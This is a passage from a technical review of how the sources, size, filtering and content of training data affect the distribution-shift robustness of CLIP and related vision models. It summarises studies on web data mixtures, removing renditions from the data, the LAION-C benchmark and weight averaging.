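The resulting classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the YFCC-15M images and captions. The two had similar effective robustness, which was higher than that of ImageNet models. The experiment doesn't remove language completely, because the labels still came from the captions, but simple word matching was enough to achieve this robustness.

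Prompts did not explain the robustness either. Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred prompt variations, including some that surrounded the class name with random words. A few raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Random guessing can have the same effect. If a model scores 60% on the standard test and 50% on the shifted one, replacing half of its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes lowers the scores to about 30% and 25%, which halves the gap even though the model has only become worse.

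For training set size, they relied on earlier studies by Taori and colleagues and others, which found that training on a random subset of the same dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions helped only by making it easy to assemble varied images. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong, because the same images gave similar robustness with or without captions. It is less certain that diversity is the cause, because the experiments compared ImageNet with YFCC without measuring the diversity of either. The gain could instead come from particular kinds of picture that ImageNet lacks, such as renditions, which its annotators had excluded.

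The role of captions also remained in dispute. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) cites another study from that year in which models trained on captions transferred to new tasks better than SimCLR models, provided the dataset was large enough and its captions were descriptive and consistent. Transfer and effective robustness are different properties, so both findings can hold. ImageNet-Captions uses noisy Flickr text, and cleaner captions might have helped more.

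### Six web sources with different strengths

If the distribution matters, some sources of web images should be better than others. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each of six sources and tested them zero-shot.

| Source | Origin | Image–text pairs | Shifts on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 million | None |
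| LAION | Web pages from the Common Crawl archive | 15.5 million | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | Stock image site | 15.5 million | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million | None |

No source produced the most robust models on every shift. On ImageNetV2, all six produced nearly the same line, so testing only on that set would not have revealed a difference between them. Wikipedia's carefully curated images did not produce more robust models than lightly filtered images did.

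The content of the sources may explain these results. Shutterstock includes many vector drawings and icons, which resemble sketches more than holiday photographs do. RedCaps consists mostly of users' own photographs, which may show objects at odd angles and in cluttered rooms, as ObjectNet does. Nguyen and colleagues did not test these explanations by removing such images.

Training on a mixture of sources did not combine their separate strengths, such as Shutterstock's on sketches and RedCaps' on ObjectNet. With 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION, the line relating standard to shifted accuracy lay between the lines for 15 million pairs from either source alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the smaller equal mixture. Nguyen and colleagues also combined 2.7 million pairs from each of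 the six sources. On every shift, training on this mixture gave less robustness than training on the best single source for that shift.

### Why mixing gives an intermediate result

A simple two-class model reproduces this result. Suppose each training image is a vector $x = y\theta + \text{noise}$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the direction $\theta$ describes how the two classes differ in that source. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the corresponding directions in the standard and shifted tests, and let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how strong the class signal is relative to the noise. Nguyen and colleagues rescale the accuracies with the probit function, which stretches the ends of the scale much as the logit does. Shifted accuracy is then very nearly proportional to standard accuracy, with

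$$\text{slope}(\theta) = \frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

The number of training images multiplies both rescaled accuracies by the same factor, so it cancels out of the slope of the line relating them. Adding images from the same source moves a classifier further along this line, which only a different source can change.

Training on two sources gives the average of their directions, weighted by the number of images in each. In an invented example, the standard test has direction (1, 0) and the shifted test has direction (0.6, 0.8), with equal noise. Source A has direction (1, 0) and source B has direction (1, 0.25).

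| Training data | Direction | Slope | Shifted accuracy when standard accuracy is 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 73% |
| Equal mixture | (1, 0.125) | 0.7 | 76% |
| Source B | (1, 0.25) | 0.8 | 79% |

The images from source A move the classifier away from the direction that works best under the shift. The proof does not show that CLIP models must behave this way, because a deep network could in principle learn separate features from each source. The experiments suggest that CLIP models at this scale behave like the simple model.

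Nguyen and colleagues also found a less compute-intensive way to predict the effect of mixing sources. They averaged the class scores of models trained separately on each source, and the combined predictions fell on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture. A developer can therefore estimate how a new source would affect robustness without retraining on the whole collection.

They recommend giving more weight to the better sources instead of sampling evenly from every available one. This advice suits a developer who knows which shift to expect. A mixture is useful to a developer who doesn't, because it avoids the worst source on each shift. Effective robustness also leaves out the gain in ordinary accuracy from having more images, and that gain raises shifted accuracy too.

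Most of the models were trained on 15 million pairs or fewer, compared with 400 million for CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger scale because earlier small CLIP models followed the same linear trend as OpenAI's large ones.

### When a second hospital lowers accuracy

An added source can do more direct harm by introducing a misleading cue. Compton, Zhang and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *When More Is Less*, a study of chest X-rays from four public datasets. In 43% of the settings they tried, a network trained on data from two hospitals did worse than one trained on a single hospital's data. They measured accuracy, over both hospitals, on the group of patients that the network handled worst. This happened even though adding the second hospital's data made the training images more like the test images.

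The cause was a correlation between hospital and disease. In an invented example, 10% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, compared with 50% from a second. If the training data comes only from the first hospital, its scanner leaves the same marks on every image, so a network can't use them to predict pneumonia. Once the developer adds the second hospital's images, those with the second scanner's marks are five times as likely to show pneumonia as those with the first's. A network that relies on these marks will miss sick patients at the first hospital and raise false alarms at the second.

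Balancing the proportion of sick patients at each hospital can remove the correlation between hospital and disease, but Compton and colleagues found that this did not always improve performance. Balancing also usually requires discarding images.

### Pretraining for camera traps

The CLIP studies tested zero-shot models, but many developers instead fine-tune a pretrained network on their own images. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied how the pretraining data affects robustness in that case. They pretrained several kinds of network on different sets of images, fine-tuned them on iWildCam's camera-trap photographs, and compared scores on familiar and new cameras. Among networks with the same score on familiar cameras, those pretrained on ImageNet score clearly higher on new cameras than those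 trained from scratch, so the researchers could test which changes to the pretraining data removed this benefit.

The number of pretraining images had the largest effect. Effective robustness fell as Ramanujan and colleagues reduced the pretraining set, whether the images came from ImageNet or from iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, still gave a noticeable gain over no pretraining, but pretraining on 5,000 gave none.

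Most forms of diversity made no difference when the number of images stayed the same:

- Classes and images per class: with 60,000 images in total, networks were equally robust whether the set had four times as many classes or four times as many images in each class. The result was the same with 300,000 images.
- Variety within a class: the team grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as birds and furniture, and drew the images for each from 4, 8 or 12 narrower classes. Robustness did not change.
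- Subject: pretraining on ImageNet's 600 classes of objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its 400 classes of animals, although iWildCam contains only animals. The animal classes gave slightly higher scores overall.

Using less detailed labels for pretraining moderately reduced robustness. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 lowered it slightly, and merging them into 17 lowered it further. Pretraining with only 5 very broad classes was still much better than no pretraining.

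Ramanujan and colleagues then compared sources of pretraining data. Pretraining on 150,000 images from ImageNet, iNaturalist or Stable Diffusion gave similar robustness. Computer-generated fractals, which look nothing like photographs, helped much less. At 1.2 million images, Stable Diffusion pictures gave slightly less robustness than real photographs, possibly because the generated pictures tend to show a single centred object without clutter.

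Pretraining on more data also doesn't always improve effective robustness. When the team fine-tuned CLIP models on iWildCam, including OpenAI's models pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, the models' scores fell on the same line as those of networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, although far more data could still raise the scores.

The results may be specific to camera traps. Pretraining did not produce a separate, more robust line on fMoW, a dataset of satellite images, or on most pairs of domains in DomainNet. One exception was fine-tuning on infographics and testing on sketches, where the quantity and labels of the pretraining data still mattered, but in a different pattern. Merging the labels into 232 classes removed the whole benefit, and 25,000 pretraining images worked as well as 150,000, though both were much worse than the full ImageNet.

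### Why the conclusions differ

Fang and colleagues found that robustness depended on the distribution of the pretraining data and not on the number of images. Ramanujan and colleagues, who varied different factors, found almost the reverse.

| Study | Change to the data | Fine-tuned for the test task | Shift tested | What affected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | ImageNet or Flickr images, with or without captions | No, apart from labels matched from Flickr text | ImageNet to other photographs, sketches and renditions | Where the images came from |
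| Nguyen and colleagues | Six web sources and mixtures of them | No | The same kinds of shift, without ImageNet-A | Source, with a different best source for each shift |
| Ramanujan and colleagues | Number of images, labels, classes, subjects and sources | Yes | Familiar to new camera traps | Number of images, then detail of labels |

"Diversity" has a different meaning in each study. Fang and colleagues used it for the difference between ImageNet and a broad collection of Flickr photographs, and Nguyen and colleagues for the number of sources in a mixture. Ramanujan and colleagues mostly varied classes and subclasses within a single collection of photographs, so their less diverse sets still contained many backgrounds, lighting conditions and camera angles. More breeds of dog may add little to the nuisance variation that a network must handle at a new camera. Robustness fell considerably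 when Ramanujan and colleagues made a much larger change, replacing photographs with fractals.

Size also affects the two settings differently. Adding images from the same distribution moves a zero-shot model along its line. Ramanujan and colleagues confirmed this with CLIP models trained on 10, 50 and 100 million pairs from LAION, which all followed much the same lines on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. In fine-tuning, the number of pretraining images affects the line itself, possibly because these images come from a different distribution than the target images, so adding more changes the overall mix of data that the network has learned from.

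The source of the images may matter less after fine-tuning. YFCC and LAION gave clearly different zero-shot robustness in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, but CLIP models pretrained on 15 million pairs from either source fell on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning on iWildCam. The two sets of tests differed in both fine-tuning and the type of shift, so they do not show which removed the difference. Experiments that remove artistic images from web data or mix styles in controlled proportions test the role of particular content more directly.

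### How fine-tuning erodes robustness

OpenAI also used ImageNet's labels to fit a linear classifier to CLIP's image vectors, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but fell on four other datasets, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R). Average accuracy across seven natural distribution shifts did not improve. CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness, mainly because its ImageNet accuracy rose without a matching rise on the shifted datasets.

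This experiment left the image network unchanged, so its vectors still contained the information that had made CLIP robust. The new classifier gave more weight to features that predict the label in ImageNet's photographs and less to features that also work in drawings. Full fine-tuning can also alter the features themselves. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning.

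Ramanujan and colleagues saw no such decline over 12 passes through iWildCam. They measured each network against a line fitted to networks that had already been fine-tuned, so their result shows only that longer fine-tuning did not reduce robustness relative to other fine-tuned networks. A network pretrained on ImageNet also has no zero-shot classifier for iWildCam's species, so it has no zero-shot robustness to lose.

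### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging tries to keep the accuracy gained in fine-tuning without losing as much robustness. If $\theta_0$ contains the network's parameters before fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ those after it, the developer uses

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For CLIP, the vectors for the written class names serve as the last layer of $\theta_0$, so both networks have the same structure. The averaged network costs no more to run than either one.

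The earlier two-cue example shows why this can work. Suppose a model uses only shape because colour was uninformative in its pretraining data. Fine-tuning it on data in which colour closely follows the target $y$ then produces the best weights for that data.

| Invented model | Shape weight | Colour weight | Error, in-distribution | Error, colour independent of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
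| Fine-tuned | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.38 |
| Average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The averaged model keeps three-quarters of the in-distribution gain and avoids three-quarters of the damage under the shift. Squared error is a convex function of a linear model's weights, so the averaged model's error is never higher than the mean of the two original models' errors.

Deep networks have no such guarantee, and averaging two unrelated networks usually gives a useless one. Averaging works better here because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and often stays fairly close to them. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on CLIP. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet's natural shifts and kept accuracy on ImageNet high. The best value of $\alpha$ depends on the shift,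 and a developer may not be able to test on that shift in advance.

### Filtering and larger datasets

Web collections are too large to use whole, so developers filter them. LAION's creators used an existing CLIP model to compare each image with its caption and removed pairs whose similarity was below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their two-class model, this kind of filter improves robustness if the filtering model is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data. The filter keeps more of the examples that agree with the filtering model, which shifts the average direction of the training data towards that model's. A model trained on the filtered data can match the filtering model's robustness but not exceed it. Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether CLIP is more robust than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl data.

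Filtering also reduces the amount of training data, which can lower accuracy. When Fang and colleagues kept only the English captions in ImageNet-Captions, the remaining captions were cleaner, but the training set shrank by about a fifth and ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.5% to 26.5%.

In 2025, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained models on up to 100 billion image–text pairs for *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. At that size, performance levelled off on many common benchmarks, which mostly contain Western images. Gains were larger on tests of cultural diversity, because the larger dataset included more rare subjects. Filtering the data with CLIP, which usually raises benchmark scores, could reduce its cultural diversity.

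The study did not measure effective robustness, but its results matter for geographic shifts such as the one between North American and French shopfronts. A filter chosen for its ImageNet score may remove the unfamiliar buildings, clothes and household objects that a classifier needs to recognise in another country. A developer who expects such a shift should compare filters on images from the places where the classifier will be used.

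## Whether web-trained models have already seen the test conditions

The test sets on which CLIP did well in 2021 were designed to differ from ImageNet, but they may not differ from the web images that CLIP trained on. CLIP's 35-point lead over ResNet-101 on ImageNet-Sketch could therefore mean that varied data taught it to recognise objects in unfamiliar styles, or only that it had trained on many sketches.

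The simplest kind of overlap is a copy of a test image in the training data. OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, so researchers usually study LAION-400M, an open collection of similar size. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Copies alone could add about 3 points at most to accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. It is harder to determine how much CLIP gains from training images that are similar to the test images without being copies.

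### Removing the closest web images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how similar two images are by the cosine similarity of their vectors in an existing CLIP model. This measure reflects both content and style. Similarity to the training data predicted accuracy well. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of about 0.38, and 69% of those whose closest training image was practically a copy. This correlation doesn't prove that the similar images helped, because the sketches that are most common on the web may also be the easiest to recognise.

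They therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again:

1. Remove duplicates from LAION-400M, which leaves 199 million pairs and hardly affects accuracy. Add ImageNet's training photographs, with captions such as "a photo of a mug".
2. For each test image $t$, find the ImageNet training image most similar to it.
3. Delete every web image that is more similar to $t$ than that ImageNet image is.
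4. Train CLIP from scratch on the remaining pairs.

In symbols, the program deletes a web image $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

Suppose the test image is a sketch of a dog, and the closest ImageNet photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The program would delete web images with a higher similarity, such as a near copy of the sketch at 0.95 and another dog sketch at 0.8, but keep a sketch of a cat at 0.5. After these deletions, the web collection contains nothing closer to the test images than ImageNet does.

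| Training data | Pairs removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set (201 million pairs) | – | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% | 43.99% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% | 44.12% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% | 45.08% |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% | 44.39% |

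Removing the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on it by 5.4 points. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score roughly 14% on the sketches, so CLIP kept about 31 points of its 36-point advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches help but cannot be the main explanation, and suggested that CLIP learns more general features from a large and diverse dataset.

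They also pointed out that the deletions left many sketches of other animals and objects in the training data, so sketches were still not a new domain for the model. Removing the whole domain would require a program that could tell drawings from photographs across 200 million images.

### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built such a program in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep the fine texture of real objects, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, have flat or simplified textures. They counted collages, pictures of text and borderline cases as ambiguous.

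They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and made them strict enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a class in a validation set belonged there. In the deduplicated LAION collection, the classifiers found 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions made up 7.9% of the collection, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The classifiers could not confidently assign most of the remaining images to either group.

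The test sets needed cleaning as well. The annotator counted 859 renditions, 119 ambiguous images and 22 natural ones in a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R. About 11% of the images in DomainNet's photographic set were renditions. The team removed such images, then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million image-text pairs. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned versions of five photographic test sets and seven sets of renditions.

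| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as a model trained on a random sample of the same size. On most of the rendition test sets, this ratio stayed at about 0.4 as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The results therefore gave no sign that more photographs would close the gap, although 57 million images is still small compared with the largest web collections.

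The loss in accuracy comes mainly from the missing renditions. The strict filter also removed ambiguous images, which might have helped the model classify renditions, but the two mixed sets excluded those images too, and accuracy still recovered when clear renditions were added.

On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which all consist of photographs, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as one trained on the full range of web images, drawings included. The model trained only on renditions also had similar effective robustness, although training on natural images improved accuracy on photographs much more.

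In the mixed sets, replacing 13 million of the 57 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered it on photographs by less than 1. Replacing another 3 million added only 1.3 points on renditions. The paper's text gives the best overall ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1, so equal shares fall within both ranges.

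Mayilvahanan and colleagues also kept each set of training photographs fixed and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Models evidently learn something from photographs that carries over to renditions, but adding a small number of renditions raised that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

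### Why both results can hold

The measurements do not conflict, because the two experiments removed different images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the most heavily pruned dataset from 2023 and found that at least 6.4% of it, or more than 11 million images, still consisted of renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. In the earlier example, pruning removed the dog sketches but left the cat sketch, and a network can presumably still learn from cat sketches how a few lines stand for ears, legs and fur.

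The later experiment suggests that much of the accuracy that survived pruning in the earlier one probably came from the remaining drawings, which makes it weaker evidence that scale and diversity taught CLIP to handle new styles. It also narrows the conclusion from the ImageNet-Captions experiments that CLIP's robustness comes from its training distribution. For sketches and paintings, other sketches and paintings are the most important part of that distribution. The exact scores from 2023 and 2024 are not comparable because the training sets differ in size and only the earlier ones included ImageNet.

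Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to remove a domain from a CLIP model without retraining it from scratch. They fine-tuned the model until a small classifier could not easily tell the model's vectors for DomainNet images from its vectors for random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after the ordinary training alone.

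This is weaker evidence than retraining, because the procedure seems to have made the model worse at DomainNet images in general without removing its knowledge of sketches. Compared with ordinary training alone, it also lowered accuracy on DomainNet's photographs from 80.7% to 73.3%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only from 31.5% to 30.7%.

### Six distortions that are rare on the web

Synthetic corruptions raise the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. They therefore designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

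- Mosaic divides the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with part of another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways, moves the colour channels apart and adds horizontal lines.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs onto it.
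- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

The test uses 273 ImageNet validation images from each of 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs. Applying each distortion at five strengths gives about 131,000 distorted images. An earlier benchmark chose corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C, whereas this one needed distortions that were unlike images on the web.

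As a measure of that, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average feature vectors and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

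The FID between LAION and LAION-C was about 70, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, so LAION-C images as a whole are less typical of the web than ImageNet-C images.

A model may have trained on images like those in a test set even when the FID between its training data and the test set is large. In an invented example with a single feature, ordinary web images have a mean of 0, glitched ones have a mean of 10, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the web collection contains no glitched images, its FID from a glitched test set is 100. If 1% of the collection is glitched, the FID is still about 98, yet a collection of 400 million would contain 4 million glitched images. FID compares whole distributions, so a rare type of image can have little effect on it. It also depends on the network that supplies the features, which in this case was itself a CLIP model.

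Distances between images may also be poor predictors of a model's accuracy. Son and colleagues scored 33 datasets by how far their images were from ImageNet and found almost no correlation (−0.10) with the accuracy of a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The correlation strengthened to −0.76 when they averaged this score with a score for how unfamiliar the class names were.

### What low accuracy on LAION-C means

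Li and colleagues also treat difficulty as a sign that LAION-C is out-of-distribution. Models with high and fairly uniform scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had widely varying scores on LAION-C. But Li and colleagues had tuned the strongest setting of each distortion until either people or a standard vision transformer performed at chance, so low scores were partly built in. A picture can also be hard to classify because the object is no longer visible, and at the strongest settings the stickers and shapes cover more than 90% of the picture.

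Fine-tuning can help show whether a model misclassifies distorted pictures because they are unfamiliar or because they are unrecognisable. The team took a large CLIP model already fine-tuned on ImageNet and trained it further on more than 336,000 pictures with the six distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. Much of the original error therefore came from a lack of suitable training, because the pictures still contained enough information to identify the class. The model may have found that information in places a person would not look, such as the visible parts of the background.

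This result is consistent with the distortions being new to the model but does not prove that they were, because training on noise also greatly improves accuracy on noisy images in networks whose earlier training data included some noisy photographs.

### People and models on the same pictures

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 responses in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. They practised on other distortions and could earn a small bonus for high accuracy. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. "Best model" in each row is the highest score in the paper's detailed results, so the model differs between rows.

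| Distortion | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Best model | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 53.6% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 78.2% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Vertical Lines | 18.8% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 23.4% | 98.6% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |

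The best models beat the best person by a wide margin on three distortions and were close or slightly ahead on two. On Mosaic, the best person was still 4.4 points ahead. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had found people more robust than ImageNet networks on nearly every distortion they tried.

These results count against the view that web-trained models recognise only distortions they saw in training. If that were true, they should have failed on pictures this strange, as the ResNet-50 largely did. The comparison with people somewhat favours the models. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the best human score on each came from about six people, while the best model score came from dozens of models.

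Part of the models' lead could also come from how they were trained. Some of them, including the EVA family, learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which is good practice for recognising pictures covered with stickers or shapes. The top EVA model scored 53.4% on Stickers, and BEiT-v2, which also trains on partly hidden images, scored 43.8%. None of the CLIP-based models in the detailed results scored above 24.6%. Mintun and colleagues similarly found that an augmentation helps most on corruptions that affect the network in a similar way. This training cannot fully explain the lead, since BEiT-v2 scored only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

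The other explanation is that models may use the background, such as a patch of water visible between the stickers on a picture of a boat.

The models and the people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. If two observers each get 70% right, chance agreement is 58%. If they actually agree on 75% of the pictures, $\kappa$ is 0.40. Between models and people, it was never much above this, and 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same pictures. The best models are robust to these distortions, but they don't appear to achieve this in the way people do.

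A more direct test would follow the 2024 experiment on renditions by removing all distorted pictures from a web collection, retraining, and measuring how much performance drops on ImageNet-C and LAION-C. Li and colleagues did not attempt this. Until someone does, the evidence that web-trained models generalise to new distortions is weaker than the evidence that they need renditions in their training data to recognise them.

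Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of LAION-C, while the average person scored 47.0%. A later test of 13 models that take both images and text suggests that accuracy alone may be a poor guide to their robustness. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions about pictures with 19 types of corruption. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, partly because some answers changed unstably from wrong to right, while the probabilities the models gave to the options became less reliable.

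### Familiar corruptions still lower accuracy in 2026

A web-trained model may not be invariant to a distortion even if it was trained on many examples of it. In their 2026 tests of CLIP and DINOv2, Liu and colleagues also measured ImageNet accuracy under nine common edits, each over a range of strengths. The table shows seven conditions. The CLIP model classified images zero-shot, while the DINOv2 model used a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels, so each model's drop in accuracy is more informative than the difference in accuracy between them.

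| Edit | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | DINOv2 (ViT-g/14) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Out-of-focus photographs are common on the web, yet defocus blur lowered CLIP's accuracy by 8.3 points and DINOv2's by 4.4. On Food-101, a dataset of dishes, frost lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.7 points and DINOv2's by 9.1. Blur and frost destroy detail, so some of the loss is unavoidable and not due to unfamiliarity with such images.

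Liu and colleagues also measured how far an edit moves a model's image vectors, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains the vectors of all the edited versions. A radius of 0 would mean full invariance. When they compared CLIP and DINOv2 models of the same size and design, DINOv2 was more stable under JPEG compression (0.038, against 0.084 for CLIP), but CLIP was more stable under defocus blur (0.108, against 0.146 for DINOv2). Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one.

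Augmentation can still provide some robustness to compression. Researchers fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 ImageNet photographs so that its vectors for compressed copies stayed close to those for the originals, much as AugMix penalises inconsistent predictions. This made the vectors more stable under compression and left accuracy on unaltered images almost unchanged.

CLIP dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested a wider group of 44 classifiers, including image–text, self-supervised and supervised models. They used the photographs of screens and prints from ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES-Diverse, and grouped the lighting and camera settings by the models' average accuracy. Average accuracy was below 20% in the worst group, although some of those settings may have left little to recognise.

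Wei and colleagues also found that synthetic corruptions can be useful even if the model has seen them before. They took images that a model classified correctly, applied nine corruption types at two strengths, and ranked the images by the average probability the model gave to the right class. In the existing photographs taken under mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest averages accounted for 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. When the images were ranked by the model's confidence on the clean versions instead, the lowest 20% accounted for 58% and 36%. A developer with a limited budget for real photographs can therefore use familiar corruptions to choose which images to test first.

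## Training on mixed domains and generalising to new combinations

Web collections contain so many styles that researchers can rarely tell which ones help a model with a given test. Some therefore build smaller collections with controlled styles and classes. Suppose a model trains on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, and the test consists of sketches of dogs. The model has seen dogs and sketches, but no sketches of dogs, so classifying the test images correctly requires compositional generalisation. If the training data had no sketches, the same test would measure domain generalisation.

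Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found that having sketches of some classes in the training data does not always help a model recognise sketches of others. Domain generalisation, where the whole style is new, is therefore not always harder than generalising to new combinations of familiar classes and styles.

### Four training mixtures

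Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on photographs and on DomainNet's five other styles. Most of the photographs came from ImageNet-Captions, and the rest came from DomainNet. The team picked 15 varied test classes, including banana, lion, pizza, saxophone and traffic light, which left 330 other DomainNet classes. With sketches as the test style, the four mixtures were as follows:

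| Mixture | Photographs | Sketches | Other four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | All classes | None | None |
| Other styles | All classes | None | All classes |
| Partial exposure, low diversity | All classes | 330 classes | None |
| Partial exposure, high diversity | All classes | 330 classes | All classes |

The test always used the same sketches from the 15 classes, and the model had to choose among all 345 class names. The team repeated the experiment with each of the other styles as the test style.

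The researchers kept the network design and training procedure the same. When they added a style, they removed other images at random to keep the total size similar, preserving the proportions of classes and styles as far as possible. A gain from adding styles is therefore unlikely to come from having more images, although the photographs-only set was slightly smaller than the others.

### Accuracy on unseen combinations

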